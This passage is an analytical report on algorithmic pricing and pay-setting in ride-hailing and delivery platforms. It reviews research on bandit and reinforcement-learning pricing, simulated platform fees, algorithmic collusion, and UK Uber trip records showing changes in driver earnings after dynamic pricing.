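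### Finding the best margin from yes and no

The algorithm has to learn the formulas 100 − 2*p* and 4*w* − 20 by varying its offers and recording who accepts. Suppose it tries fares of £34 and £36 and gets 32 and 28 requests. It then tries pay of £12 and £13, at which drivers will serve 28 and 32 trips. The straight lines through these points are the demand and supply curves, and from them the algorithm can calculate the fare of £35 and the pay of £12.50.

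Riders' and drivers' responses to a price are noisy and vary with the hour and the weather. A platform therefore fits an acceptance curve, which gives the probability that someone will accept each price, and keeps updating it. *Joint pricing and matching for dynamic high-capacity ride-sharing considering passengers' choice uncertainty* (2026), for example, fits a quadratic curve to survey answers about the discount people would want for sharing a ride with a given detour. A bandit algorithm can instead favor the prices that have earned the highest average margin so far, without fitting a curve.

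*Dynamic Pricing in Two-Sided Markets* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that a platform can learn to set prices from little information. In the paper's model, the platform posts prices without knowing the most each buyer would pay or the least each seller would accept, and sees only whether each one accepts. An algorithm's regret is the total it loses over *T* rounds compared with an algorithm that knew these limits from the start. For the paper's profit-seeking algorithm, regret grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *T*, which rises only from about 1.9 at a thousand rounds to 2.6 at a million.

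They then ran their algorithms in randomly drawn markets with 100 or 500 traders on each side. The profit-seeking algorithm kept 47.82% of the highest possible surplus for the platform and wasted about a quarter, leaving the traders roughly another quarter. This is close to the worked example, where the platform gets exactly half and a quarter is lost. Another algorithm, which learned from the same kind of answers but aimed at total surplus, achieved over 99% of the highest possible surplus and left almost all of it to the traders. Both algorithms could learn, so the difference came from their objectives.

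A platform's profit on a trip also doesn't depend on which driver takes it. Suppose two drivers accept an offer of £14, but one would have accepted as little as £6 and the other no less than £13. The platform earns the same margin from either, while the driver's surplus is £8 in one case and £1 in the other. Feng and colleagues found that this makes profit easier for an algorithm to learn to maximize than total surplus. When all buyers face one price and all sellers another, an algorithm that aims at total surplus can keep losing a fixed amount per round forever, even with only three buyers and three sellers, because less suitable traders crowd out better ones while it experiments.

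These results assume that people accept any offer that leaves them no worse off. A driver who knew that accepting £11 today would bring more £11 offers tomorrow might refuse, losing the trip but raising the algorithm's estimate of the lowest pay drivers will accept. When the algorithm learns one curve for everybody, most of the benefit goes to other drivers, so few have much reason to refuse alone. If offers were set individually, the driver who refused would get more of the benefit.

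### An algorithm for paying no more than necessary

*Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* (Nouli, Parmentier and Schiffer, 2025) gives an unusually complete method for setting worker pay. Requests and workers arrive at random. When a worker appears, the platform offers pay for each open request, and the worker picks one or leaves. The platform's reward is the revenue from each served request minus the worker's pay, with a penalty for any request that expires unserved.

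The algorithm first collects data by offering random pay between 40% and 85% of each request's value. From the answers, it fits an acceptance curve. In the case of a single request, the curve has this form:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{e^{(c-a)/\mu}}{1 + e^{(c-a)/\mu}}$$

Here *c* is the pay offered and *a* is the worker's typical reservation pay, which depends on features of the request and of the worker's group. At *c* = *a*, the worker accepts half the time. The parameter μ measures how unpredictable the worker is. When μ is small, a slightly higher offer makes a worker who would probably decline almost certain to accept.

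The algorithm also trains a neural network to estimate the value of leaving a request open for a later worker. With both estimates in hand, it can calculate the best offer directly. For request *i*, unless it is about to expire, the formula is

$$c_i = r_i - \Delta_i - m$$

where *r* is the value of the request to the platform, Δ is the value of keeping it open and *m* is the platform's margin. A request on the point of expiring gets extra pay, equal to the penalty the platform would otherwise incur. The margin *m* is the same for all the requests on offer, and it grows when the worker finds them more attractive.

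Suppose a request brings in £20, the platform expects no other worker to come along later, and μ is £1. For a worker who typically needs £11 to take the job, the formula gives an offer of £12.82, which the worker accepts 86% of the time. For a worker who typically needs £8, it gives £10.18. The second worker is offered £2.64 less for the same job because it suits them better or because they have fewer alternatives.

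Nouli and colleagues tested the method on requests from New York taxi records, with simulated workers. They compared it with two simpler rules, one of which pays a fixed percentage of the request's value, much like a traditional commission. They scored each method against the earnings of a platform with perfect foresight, set at 100%. When workers had weak preferences about location, the learned policy scored 92.6% and the simpler rules 83.0% and 84.6%. With strong preferences, the learned policy scored 85.3% and the simpler rules 60.3% and 65.2%.

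The researchers attribute the improvement largely to avoiding "excessive compensation". In the weak-preference test, every policy used about 55% of the workers, so the platform gained by paying workers less rather than by finding work for more of them. Accepted offers exceeded the estimated minimum workers would accept by 3.3 units of money under the learned policy, compared with 9.8 and 9.0 under the simpler rules. In the strong-preference test, the excess was 3.1 under the learned policy, compared with 25.6 and 18.3. In this report's terms, the excess is roughly the drivers' surplus, and the learned policy moved between 63% and 88% of it to the platform.

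Errors in the curve hurt the platform more when they underestimate the pay workers need. With an overestimate, the platform overpays a little but still gets the work done. If the estimate is far too low, workers refuse nearly everything, and in extreme cases the score in the synthetic tests fell to around zero. A cautious platform therefore has some reason to pay more than the estimated minimum, by a margin that shrinks as the estimates improve.

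### From one curve to many

In the worked market, all 30 drivers earn £12.50, although half of them would accept £8.75. Suppose the platform learns to recognize that half from their past answers, their hours or the areas where they work, and pays them £8.75. Riders notice nothing, and the same 30 trips run. The platform gains £56.25 an hour, and the drivers' surplus falls by half, from £112.50 to £56.25. If the platform knew exactly what each rider would pay and each driver would accept, it could run all 60 worthwhile trips, which is fully efficient, and keep the entire £1,350 surplus.

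Nouli and colleagues show how much a platform can gain from distinguishing between groups of workers. In a test with three groups, a policy with one curve for everyone scored 75.5%, lower than either simple rule, while a policy with a curve for each group scored 89.5%. When all three groups got the same offers, the group willing to work for the least got more than it needed, because the offers had to be high enough to attract the other two.

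A platform can also personalize riders' fares. *Adaptive Optimisation of Ride-Pooling Personalised Fares in a Stochastic Framework* (2025) describes an operator that estimates each traveler's value of time from day to day and uses the estimate to predict whether that traveler would accept a shared ride at a given discount. The operator then uses this prediction to set the traveler's fare. A traveler who has shown little concern about delay needs a smaller discount to share.

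Separate prices can also help the people who receive them. Feng and colleagues' surplus-seeking algorithm solves its crowding-out problem by splitting each side into at most two groups with different prices. It offers a safe price to traders who are sure to accept and tests other prices only on the rest. An individual discount can also let someone take a trip they couldn't otherwise afford.

### Who pays for the experiments

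The algorithm learns by testing different pay offers on drivers. Take a £20 trip and a driver who will accept no less than £11. If test offers are spread evenly over the range that Nouli and colleagues used, they run from £8 to £17, and the driver refuses the third of them that fall below £11. The accepted offers average £14. The driver's surplus, meaning pay above £11, averages £2 across all offers, compared with £3 if every offer were £14. Some drivers gain from the experiment, and a few get £17, but the refusals also leave riders waiting.

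The platform also loses its margin when a driver refuses a trip, but it keeps the information about what pay the driver will accept. After the test, it can offer this driver a little over £11, so the driver loses money during the test and earns less afterwards. A legal pay floor would rule out the lowest test offers if it applied to each trip.

Nouli and colleagues add random noise to offers while training the value estimates, but they chose a final policy that always makes the same offer in the same situation so that workers could predict their income. Most markets change too often for a platform to stop testing altogether. When a competitor enters or fuel prices rise, the old estimates of what people will accept are no longer accurate.

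### DiDi's early experiment with fares

The 2019 pricing design mentioned earlier, DiDi's *InBEDE* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues), used a bandit to multiply each base fare by one of seven factors, from 0.85 to 1.15. The bandit's reward was the driver's expected income from the trip plus the value of moving the driver to the destination. A rider going from a quiet area to a busy one could therefore get a discount. The system used no information about individual customers.

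The researchers tested the bandit in DiDi's simulator on one day of requests from each of two Chinese cities, about 200,000 in one and a million in the other. It raised most fares. In the smaller city, it chose the maximum increase of 15% for 73% of requests when riders were least sensitive to price, and for 57% even when they were far more sensitive. Under the reward formula, the platform's cut is a share of the base fare, so the driver receives the entire increase. A reward that favors drivers can therefore hurt riders, who enter the formula only through their probability of accepting the fare.

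Chen and colleagues noticed that their algorithm recommended much higher fares than most platforms charge, and attributed the gap to customer satisfaction and competition. The reward included neither, so they limited fare increases by hand. In one version, each of the three possible increases could apply to no more than 5% of requests. In the strictest version, no fare could rise. In the smaller city, the strictest version discounted 19% of requests, and its total reward was on average 4.3% below that of a system that optimized only dispatch.

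### Whether a longer horizon protects people

A platform that drives people away loses their future business. Defenders of a narrow reward can therefore argue that the problem is a short planning horizon, and that an algorithm with a long enough horizon would treat drivers and riders well because doing so would increase its reward.

The worked market supports part of this argument. Drivers have few alternatives over an hour, but over a year they can find other work or sell the car, so supply responds more strongly to pay. Suppose that, over the longer period, drivers will serve 12*w* − 180 trips. The no-margin price is still £20, but each £1 change in pay now changes supply by three times as much. An income-maximizing platform would then pay £17.50 rather than £12.50. Drivers would still lose £2.50 per trip, a third of the earlier £7.50 because supply is three times as responsive. Since riders'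 behavior hasn't changed, the fare is still £35 and only 30 trips run.

Averages also hide differences between drivers. Suppose a platform earns £200 a week from each driver and could earn £220 by cutting pay. If 1% of drivers quit each week, each driver is worth £200 / 0.01 = £20,000 to the platform, ignoring discounting. For a driver who has a rival's app open, the cut would raise the weekly chance of quitting to 2% and lower the driver's value to £11,000. For a driver who is paying off a car and has no other work, it would raise the chance only to 1.05%, and the driver's value would rise to about £20,950. An algorithm that maximized this undiscounted value and could tell the two drivers apart would cut only the second driver's pay.

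Even the first driver is protected from a pay cut only if they are hard to replace. If the platform can recruit another driver for £500, an extra 1% chance each week that the first one quits costs it an average of £5 a week, far less than the £20 it gains from the cut.

Fisher estimates how much the threat of leaving protects drivers in practice. In Fisher's model of a ride-hailing market, monopsony power multiplies the driver's share of the fare by ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the percentage change in the hours drivers supply to the platform when hourly earnings change by 1%. Drivers would keep half of the share they would get without monopsony power if ε were 1, and 91% of it if ε were 10. For Uber in the US, Fisher's central estimate of ε is 4.27, which gives 81%. After fares and waiting times adjust, drivers' earnings are 15% lower than they would be without monopsony power.

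A key input to this estimate is how busy drivers were over the six months after randomized price changes, long enough for many of them to join or leave. The platform in Fisher's model therefore accounts for drivers leaving, and still profits from holding down their pay. The result assumes that Uber maximizes profit, and it describes the company's average commission rather than any particular algorithm. Fisher finds much stronger competition for riders than for drivers, which fits the idea that people who can switch easily are better protected. Lower driver pay still hurts riders somewhat in the model, because it means fewer drivers and longer waits.

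Most published pricing algorithms have horizons too short for the argument to apply. InBEDE's horizon ends when the day ends or the driver logs off. In Nouli and colleagues' model, each worker leaves after one decision, so nobody can quit over a series of poor offers. *Dynamic multi-agent deep reinforcement learning-based pricing and incentivization approach in multimodal transportation* (2026) trains an agent to set fares for profit in a simulated city but does not model drivers' decisions about whether to work. The personalized fares for shared rides are an exception, because the operator weighs the current value of a ride against the traveler's long-term attraction to the service. At DiDi, the restraint came from researchers who capped the increases, not from anything the algorithm had learned.

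### What is known about live pricing

A live pricing system could predict whether a rider or driver will accept an offer and then calculate the best price without reinforcement learning, or it could use a bandit or full reinforcement learning. It could also combine these approaches, as Nouli and colleagues' method does by predicting acceptance, calculating pay and learning a value function. The choice of method affects drivers and riders less than what the system maximizes and what information it has about them.

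The documented deployments are mostly in dispatch, and companies may not use the methods that published research describes. Rawat mentions a bandit designed for DiDi's dispatch that was never used at scale because the live system could not easily report its overall performance in real time.

The closest public example for fares also comes from DiDi. In *Spatio-temporal Incentives Optimization for Ride-hailing Services with Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Li and Qin (2022) trained an algorithm on past trips to choose discounts of up to 25% for riders who had asked for a price. They write that they applied it to a real ride-hailing system. The reward is the increase in the probability of a request multiplied by the fare, and a separate budget caps total discounts. For a $40 trip, a discount that raised the probability of a request by 15 percentage points would earn a reward of about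 $5.16 after discounting for time. The algorithm treats all riders alike, and its horizon is one day. It doesn't set the base fare or the driver's pay.

Uber publishes the inputs to its prices but not the type of algorithm that sets them. The inputs to rider fares include distance, expected duration, traffic, demand and the number of available drivers. Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained* lists trip details and demand among the inputs to driver pay. Uber says that it does not personalize rider fares, though it may personalize promotions for both riders and drivers, and that a promotion can only lower a rider's price. This policy limits personalized pricing, but personal discounts can still lead riders to pay different prices for the same trip. If everyone sees a £24 fare and only the riders who seem likely to refuse it get £4 off, the others pay £4 more.

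Fisher quotes Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, as saying that the platform "optimizes for an average take-rate". Individual trips can have very different margins and still produce the same average, and the average doesn't show how the algorithm chooses those margins.

Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch told The Markup in 2022 that an algorithm like the one behind Uber's driver offers could learn "the lowest rate a driver will take for a ride". Toh added that there was no evidence Uber was doing this, and that the secrecy made it impossible to check. Outsiders have to infer what the algorithm does from its results. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses UK trip records to show that Uber's cut rose after it introduced dynamic pricing.

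## What simulated platforms learn when rewarded with revenue

When a live platform's take rate rises, outsiders can't tell whether the cause was the algorithm's reward, a change in the market or a manager's decision. In a simulation, researchers choose the reward, train the algorithm and measure what each party gains or loses. They also decide how the simulated customers and sellers behave, which limits how far the results apply to a real city.

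### A platform that sets its own fees

In *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling*, Ma (2026) trains a platform whose reward is its fee income. The experiments first appeared in *Platform Behavior under Market Shocks* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022). They are modeled on food delivery, so the sellers are restaurants rather than drivers. Restaurants are in a similar position to drivers because both depend on the platform for customers and the reward includes neither group's earnings.

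The market has ten buyers and ten sellers. Each seller offers one type of food at a fixed price, and production costs 20% to 40% of that price. Buyers have their own tastes and know only some of the sellers. They can order directly from a seller they know, but this takes effort, and a shock such as a lockdown makes it much harder. The platform removes that effort and introduces buyers to new sellers. In return, it charges buyers and sellers subscription fees and takes a percentage of each sale from the seller.

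Each simulation lasts 12 periods, roughly months, with the shock in the middle six. The platform sets its fees at the start of each period. Buyers and sellers then decide whether to join by comparing what they would gain on and off the platform, though they are somewhat reluctant to change their previous choice. A seller who makes no profit for two periods in a row closes permanently. The algorithm receives data only on what happens on the platform and learns which fees bring in the most income over the whole simulation.

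The platform increased total welfare (its own income plus everyone else's surplus), especially during the shock, when few direct orders were worth the effort. But it also learned to raise its fees as far as it could while buyers and sellers had few alternatives. Some sellers couldn't afford the fees and closed, which left buyers with worse options. Once the shock had passed, buyers and sellers together were worse off than in the same market without a platform.

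| Share of sellers who went bankrupt | No platform | Reward is revenue | Reward also counts users' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sellers | 55% | 57% | 29% |
| Sellers with mainstream products | 33% | 46% | 28% |
| Sellers with niche products | 88% | 45% | 17% |
| Cheapest quarter of sellers | 52% | 81% | 43% |

The revenue-trained platform hardly changed the total number of bankruptcies, but niche sellers survived more often and cheap sellers, who had little margin to pay the fees, failed more often. In the last column, the reward also includes 40% of the surplus that buyers and sellers get from using the platform. That change alone halved the bankruptcy rate, so in this market rewarding revenue alone caused much of the damage.

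### Taxes, fee caps and fixed fees

Ma then tested whether regulation could prevent the damage. In the first set of tests, Ma taxed the platform's income from particular fees at 20%, and the platform responded by raising other fees. When the tax fell on its percentage of sales, for example, it cut that percentage and raised subscription fees. Sellers on the platform gained, but buyers lost. Total welfare still fell after the shock under every tax, and rates of 40% and 60% produced similar patterns.

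Capping only the percentage fee, at 10%, failed in much the same way. The platform raised its subscription fees, and more buyers and sellers stayed away. Uber Eats reacted similarly to a real cap. The day after Jersey City limited the company's commission to 10%, Uber Eats added a $3 delivery fee for customers and reduced the area in which restaurants could deliver.

Capping all three fees worked better. With each subscription limited to 2 units of money and the percentage fee to 10%, total welfare was about the same after the shock as before it. But a regulator would need to know a lot about the market to set such caps. The test also required the platform to send every buyer to the most suitable seller, so the platform couldn't make up for the caps by changing its matches.

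In the final test, Ma fixed the fees at the levels the platform would have chosen without a shock and let the algorithm learn how to match buyers with sellers. The algorithm could set a minimum standard for how well a seller suited the buyer, then choose from the sellers who met it either the one who brought in the most revenue or the one with the lowest surplus on the platform so far in that period.

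Before and during the shock, the platform mostly favored the sellers with the lowest surplus. Sellers who stayed in business kept paying their subscriptions, so helping them survive increased the platform's income. Because buyers had few alternatives during the shock, the platform could give them slightly worse matches without losing their orders. As the shock faded, the platform learned to raise the minimum standard.

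| With fees fixed | Always the best match for the buyer | Learned matching |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers who went bankrupt | 44% | 34% |
| Total welfare | 973.1 | 989.4 |
| Platform income | 241.6 | 261.3 |
| Buyers' and sellers' surplus (the difference) | 731.5 | 728.2 |

Ma interprets the higher income and welfare as a sign that the platform's interests were aligned with the regulator's. But the platform's income rose by more than total welfare did, so the financial benefit went to the platform. Although learned matching kept more sellers in business, the combined surplus of buyers and sellers fell slightly, by an amount within the uncertainty of the estimates.

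### Why the platform helped weaker sellers

Wang and colleagues illustrate the logic with a lockdown market of two buyers and two sellers, which is simple enough to solve without reinforcement learning. Each buyer makes 200 requests. Seller 1 is the better match for half of Buyer 1's requests, and Seller 2 is the better match for the other half and for all of Buyer 2's. Each seller earns 1 unit per sale and has fixed costs of 100.

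If the platform always picks the best match, Seller 1 makes 100 sales and has nothing left to pay a subscription fee. The platform earns more by setting a seller fee of 300, which excludes Seller 1 and takes everything Seller 2 earns above costs. If the platform can instead choose the matches, it sends all of Buyer 1's requests to Seller 1. Each seller then makes 200 sales and can pay a fee of 100.

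| Surplus or income | No platform | Best match only | Platform chooses matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 0 | 520 | 560 |
| Buyer 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Buyer 2 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Seller 1 | Bankrupt | Bankrupt | 0 |
| Seller 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 600 | 660 |

More flexible matching saves Seller 1 and brings the total close to its maximum of 680, but both sellers still get no surplus. Buyer 2 also loses everything it gained under the best-match rule, because the platform raises the buyers' subscription from 110 to 180.

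The equivalent in ride-hailing would be to offer more trips to the drivers who have earned the least. A platform that charges drivers a subscription would have the same reason to do this as the simulated platform. A platform that earns money only from trips gains from keeping a struggling driver only when losing that driver would reduce the number of completed trips.

The rest of Ma's dissertation uses mathematical analysis rather than a learning platform. In one part, Ma studies how much total welfare is lost when a platform introduces buyers to sellers in the way that maximizes its own revenue. No welfare is lost if all sellers offer the same good. In other markets, the loss can approach half of the achievable welfare, and Ma does not rule out larger losses.

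Another part is about services such as Netflix, which buy content and sell it as a bundle. If the platform knows the quality of a producer's work, it can offer exactly what the producer would earn by selling alone, just as a platform can pay a driver only the reservation pay. If it doesn't know the quality, it has to pay some producers more, so they keep part of their surplus.

A platform can also profit at buyers' expense through its rankings. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates six sellers and a platform that can rank products by quality or by how much sellers bid for a good position. AI shopping agents make the purchases and favor products at the top of the list. When only the platform learned, it gave heavy weight to bids, and consumer surplus fell by 27.0%. When sellers also learned how to bid and write persuasive descriptions, surplus fell by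 37.1%. The harm disappeared when Affonso removed the agents' biases.

### Two driverless fleets in one city

In *Competitive Multi-Operator Reinforcement Learning for Joint Pricing and Fleet Rebalancing*, Toft, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) test whether being able to switch to a competing platform protects passengers when both operators are learning. Each operator's reward is its fares minus the cost of running its driverless cars. Every three minutes, each operator sets prices for each part of the city and repositions its idle cars.

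The simulations cover 7 pm to 8 pm and draw on real taxi trips in three cities. Passengers choose between the operators and another way to travel, based on fare, travel time and their wage. They give up if no car comes within six minutes. The researchers compare a single operator with two operators that split the same fleet equally.

| One operator → two operators | San Francisco | Washington, DC | South Manhattan |
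|---|---|---|---|
| Total cars | 374 | 1,096 | 650 |
| Average fare (past fares = 1) | 0.88 → 0.66 | 1.02 → 0.90 | 1.02 → 0.96 |
| Average wait, minutes | 1.57 → 1.90 | 0.64 → 1.72 | 1.71 → 2.05 |
| Passengers served | 1,274 → 1,379 | 3,860 → 4,414 | 3,528 → 3,561 |
| Share of requests served | 76% → 64% | 93% → 78% | 80% → 68% |
| Combined profit | $12,286 → $10,415 | $16,816 → $13,461 | $18,504 → $17,481 |

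Competition cut fares by about 26% in San Francisco, 12% in Washington and 6% in South Manhattan. More people traveled, but waits grew longer and a smaller share of requests led to a trip. The results suggest that lower fares caused the longer waits, although Toft and colleagues attribute them to splitting the fleet. When they held fares fixed and let the operators learn only where to send cars, waits with two operators were no longer than with one. Lower fares attracted 18% to 38% more requests, while the number of cars stayed the same.

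The operators also had little reason to shorten waits. Passengers in the model don't consider the likely wait when choosing an operator, so an operator loses no revenue by making them wait five minutes, though it can lose the fare if the wait runs to a sixth.

In a separate test in South Manhattan, average wages varied between areas from $10 to $30 an hour. Both operators moved cars from low-income areas to high-income ones, where demand was concentrated, and raised prices because passengers there were willing to pay more. Under the model's assumptions, a $1 fare increase deters someone earning $10 an hour three times as much as someone earning $30, so a profit reward favors richer areas. Toft and colleagues did not run this test with a single operator, so it doesn't show that competition caused the shift.

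Dividing the fleet unequally weakened competition. When one operator had a tenth of the cars, it charged 1.10 times past fares, compared with 0.96 times under an equal split. It had too few cars to gain much from undercutting its rival.

### When competitors learn to keep prices high

Two learning operators may also learn that they both earn more if neither undercuts the other. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple algorithms can learn this without communicating. The algorithms used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward from each action in each situation. In each round, two sellers chose among 15 prices after seeing the prices from the previous round.

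The researchers measured the result on a scale from 0, the profit under ordinary competition, to 100%, the profit if the sellers acted as a monopoly:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

Here π̄ is the average profit the algorithms earned, πᴹ the monopoly profit and πᴺ the competitive profit. Across a wide range of learning settings, Δ was between 70% and 90%. If one seller cut its price, the other temporarily cut its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This punishment made undercutting unprofitable.

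A longer planning horizon can help competing platforms avoid undercutting each other, which complicates the argument that it protects people. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, future profit counted for much less, and Δ (the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that sellers captured) fell from over 80% to 16%. Short-sighted sellers had less reason to fear a price war.

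In a typical setting, the algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour, although prices began to rise much earlier. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster, at least in some runs. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the research, notes that there is little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices. It also describes an experiment in which collusion broke down when algorithms moved from their training environment to a different market.

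Some evidence comes from real markets. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a study of petrol stations in which pricing software raised margins only in areas with more than one station. If the software had simply become better at judging what customers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too.

The outcome also depends on what information the algorithms receive. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had language models set prices for two sellers of an identical product. The cheaper seller got all the customers. Total surplus was fixed, so prices determined only how it was divided. Consumers received 15% of the surplus when the models received the full recent history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round. They received 95% when the models received a summary of their own results and updated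 their pricing plan every 25 rounds.

Both setups used versions of the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. In a related market, the researchers changed one feature at a time. Summarizing the history or hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the markup above the competitive level, while changing the form of the model's answer did not reduce it. But when they paired models with different setups, prices sometimes stayed high even though one model couldn't see the other's prices. They ran each of those pairings only once.

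### From a simulated market to a real city

These experiments show that a reward can be enough to produce a behavior. Ma's platform raised its fees during a crisis without any instruction to exploit it, and changing only the reward reduced the harm. Audits of live platforms can rarely isolate the reward's effect this way, because companies seldom change only the reward and publish the results.

The size of a simulated effect is much less informative. Ma lists collecting data from existing markets as the first step toward using such simulations to guide real policy. The simulated rise of around 50% in platform orders did resemble the surge in Atlanta after the city's 2020 stay-at-home order. That comparison supports the model of demand, but it doesn't test the predicted fees or bankruptcies.

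Training can also stop short of the most profitable policy. When Toft and colleagues let operators in South Manhattan control only prices, the two competitors together earned $18,632, about 10% more than a single operator with the same number of cars. The single operator could have charged similar prices, so it probably hadn't learned the best policy. A real company with more data and computing power might find more profitable policies than the simulated one did.

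The simulated people also have few ways to respond. Ma's sellers can leave the platform, but they can't raise their menu prices to cover its fees or collectively refuse to pay them. Toft and colleagues' passengers can't switch operators for later trips after a long wait, and the cars are driverless, so there are no drivers who could quit. The language-model drivers in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* have more freedom, and each tries to maximize its own net income. Real drivers also have families, debts and colleagues, and it is unclear how closely a language model's choices would match theirs.

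These omissions can bias the results in either direction. If drivers can organize a mass log-off, cutting their pay may cost a platform more than a simulation predicts. But drivers with few alternatives may keep working after a pay cut that would have made a simulated driver leave.

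## What trip records show about drivers' pay

In 2023, Uber stopped taking a fixed 25% of each fare in the UK and began setting fares and driver pay separately for every trip. Binns and colleagues compared drivers' records from before and after the change. In the year that followed, the drivers in their sample earned 14% less per logged-in hour, after inflation. Uber's mean take rate stayed at 25%, but the median rose to 29%. Most of the fall in hourly pay seems to have come from longer waits rather than lower pay while driving.

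American records, which come from far fewer drivers, suggest that Uber now keeps over half the fare in some cities. Uber puts its share at 21%. Much of the gap depends on which parts of the fare count as Uber's share.

### How the researchers got the records

UK and EU law lets people ask an organization for the data it holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, made these requests on drivers' behalf and shared Uber's replies with the researchers. The replies covered 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. A typical reply had 40 to 45 files from Uber's internal systems. No trip number linked the payments to the journeys, so the researchers matched them by time.

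Drivers helped choose what to measure. At one session, 15 of them looked at charts of work data and discussed what they wanted to know. They asked about waiting time and whether refusing trips brought fewer offers. They also asked about Uber's cut, because their weekly statements no longer showed what riders paid. One driver had resorted to asking a passenger, which Uber has since banned, and said, "The lady paid £64 but I was getting exactly 50%".

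The drivers were volunteers, and people who sign up with a campaigning organization may have had more trouble with Uber than most drivers. The sample was also a small part of Uber's UK workforce of about 100,000. In the sample, 58% of drivers were under 40, compared with 32% of all private-hire drivers in the London regulator's figures. A 2019 study with access to Uber's own records found that 52% of Uber drivers were under 40, so the sample may be closer to Uber's workforce than to the wider trade.

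### Pay with and without waiting time

Uber counts a driver's working time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal also counted standby time, when a driver is logged in and available, and the UK Supreme Court upheld its view in 2021. Uber still pays only for the shorter period. Binns and colleagues calculated hourly pay both ways:

| Average hourly pay, after inflation | Year before | Year after | Change |
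|---|---|---|---|
| Including standby time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Excluding standby time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

None of these figures deducts fuel, insurance or maintenance, so drivers' real earnings were lower.

Dividing the first row by the second suggests that drivers had a trip for roughly 60% of their logged-in time in the first year and 53% in the second. If only the waits had changed, pay including standby would have fallen to about £19.64, so waiting accounts for around four fifths of the £3.14 drop. This is consistent with the study's direct count, in which time on trips stayed about the same while standby time rose by over an hour a week from 2022. In most months since 2023, drivers spent longer waiting for work than carrying passengers.

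A pay algorithm alone could not easily cause this. Waits get longer when more drivers share the same number of trips, and drivers at the session blamed recruitment. One described "10,000 new drivers on the road". Higher fares could also have lengthened waits by reducing demand. Uber has little reason to prevent longer waits, since it doesn't pay drivers for standby time and more idle drivers make pickups faster.

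The study has no comparison group of drivers who stayed on the old system. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that passenger demand, traffic and the size of the workforce may all have changed in the same period, so the 14% figure is not an estimate of the effect of dynamic pricing.

### Drivers who stayed throughout

The overall averages also mix drivers who left with drivers who joined. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Their average hourly pay, including standby time, fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this £1.45 drop larger than the one across the whole sample, although the whole-sample drop was £3.14. They probably adjusted only the whole-sample figures for inflation, in which case the real loss for continuing drivers was larger than £1.45.

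The researchers also conclude that inequality between drivers increased. They split the 114 drivers into the 21 whose pay rose and the 93 whose pay fell, and show that the two groups earned similar amounts before the change and different amounts afterwards. But sorting drivers by whether their pay rose guarantees such a gap. Some drivers do better and others worse in any year, so the researchers would need to compare this gap with the gap from the same kind of split in an earlier year, when Uber still took a fixed commission. The finding that more drivers lost pay than gained it doesn't have this problem.

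### How a steady 25% can hide a larger cut

Under the fixed commission, the mean and median take rates were both 25%. After the change, Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips and made a loss on others, where it paid the driver more than the rider had paid. The low and negative take rates balanced the high ones, so the mean stayed at 25%, but only 46% of drivers still received an average of 75% or more of the fare.

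A mean that counts every trip equally can also miss a rise in Uber's share of the money. Take five trips with total fares of £100:

| Fare | Uber's cut at 25% | New take rate | Uber's new cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £2.50 | −5% | −£0.50 |
| £10 | £2.50 | 25% | £2.50 |
| £20 | £5.00 | 29% | £5.80 |
| £20 | £5.00 | 36% | £7.20 |
| £40 | £10.00 | 40% | £16.00 |
| **£100** | **£25.00** | **Mean 25%, median 29%** | **£31.00** |

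The mean take rate is unchanged, but drivers receive £69 instead of £75. Uber earns more because it now takes its highest percentages from its most expensive trips. Binns and colleagues found this pattern in the UK records, where Uber's take rate rose with the fare.

They also found that drivers earned less per minute on trips where Uber took a larger percentage of the fare, and concluded that drivers lose out by choosing higher fares. That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose ten-minute trips cost the rider £10 or £20 and pay the driver £8 or £12, with all four combinations equally common. Drivers average £10 at both fares. Yet Uber's percentage is highest, at 60%, on trips with a £20 fare and £8 pay, and lowest, at −20%, on trips with a £10 fare and £12 pay, so drivers earn less where the percentage is highest than where it is lowest. The UK pattern is good evidence that pay no longer follows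 the fare, but not that a higher fare lowers pay.

The study's largest figure is a 38% rise in platform surplus per hour that drivers spend on trips, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. These amounts are before Uber's other costs.

I would not attribute much of this rise to dynamic pricing.

The earlier period covers the pandemic, and according to the paper, Uber's commission was 20% until 2021. The paper mentions no inflation adjustment for these two figures. UK consumer prices rose by roughly a fifth between the two periods. If fares had kept pace, that and the earlier rise in commission from 20% to 25% would together have raised the surplus by about 32% without any change in how Uber set prices.

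From February 2022 to February 2023, the fare field in Uber's files no longer matched what riders paid, so there are no take rates for the year just before dynamic pricing arrived. The surplus could have jumped at that point or climbed steadily beforehand.

### Whether pay became unpredictable

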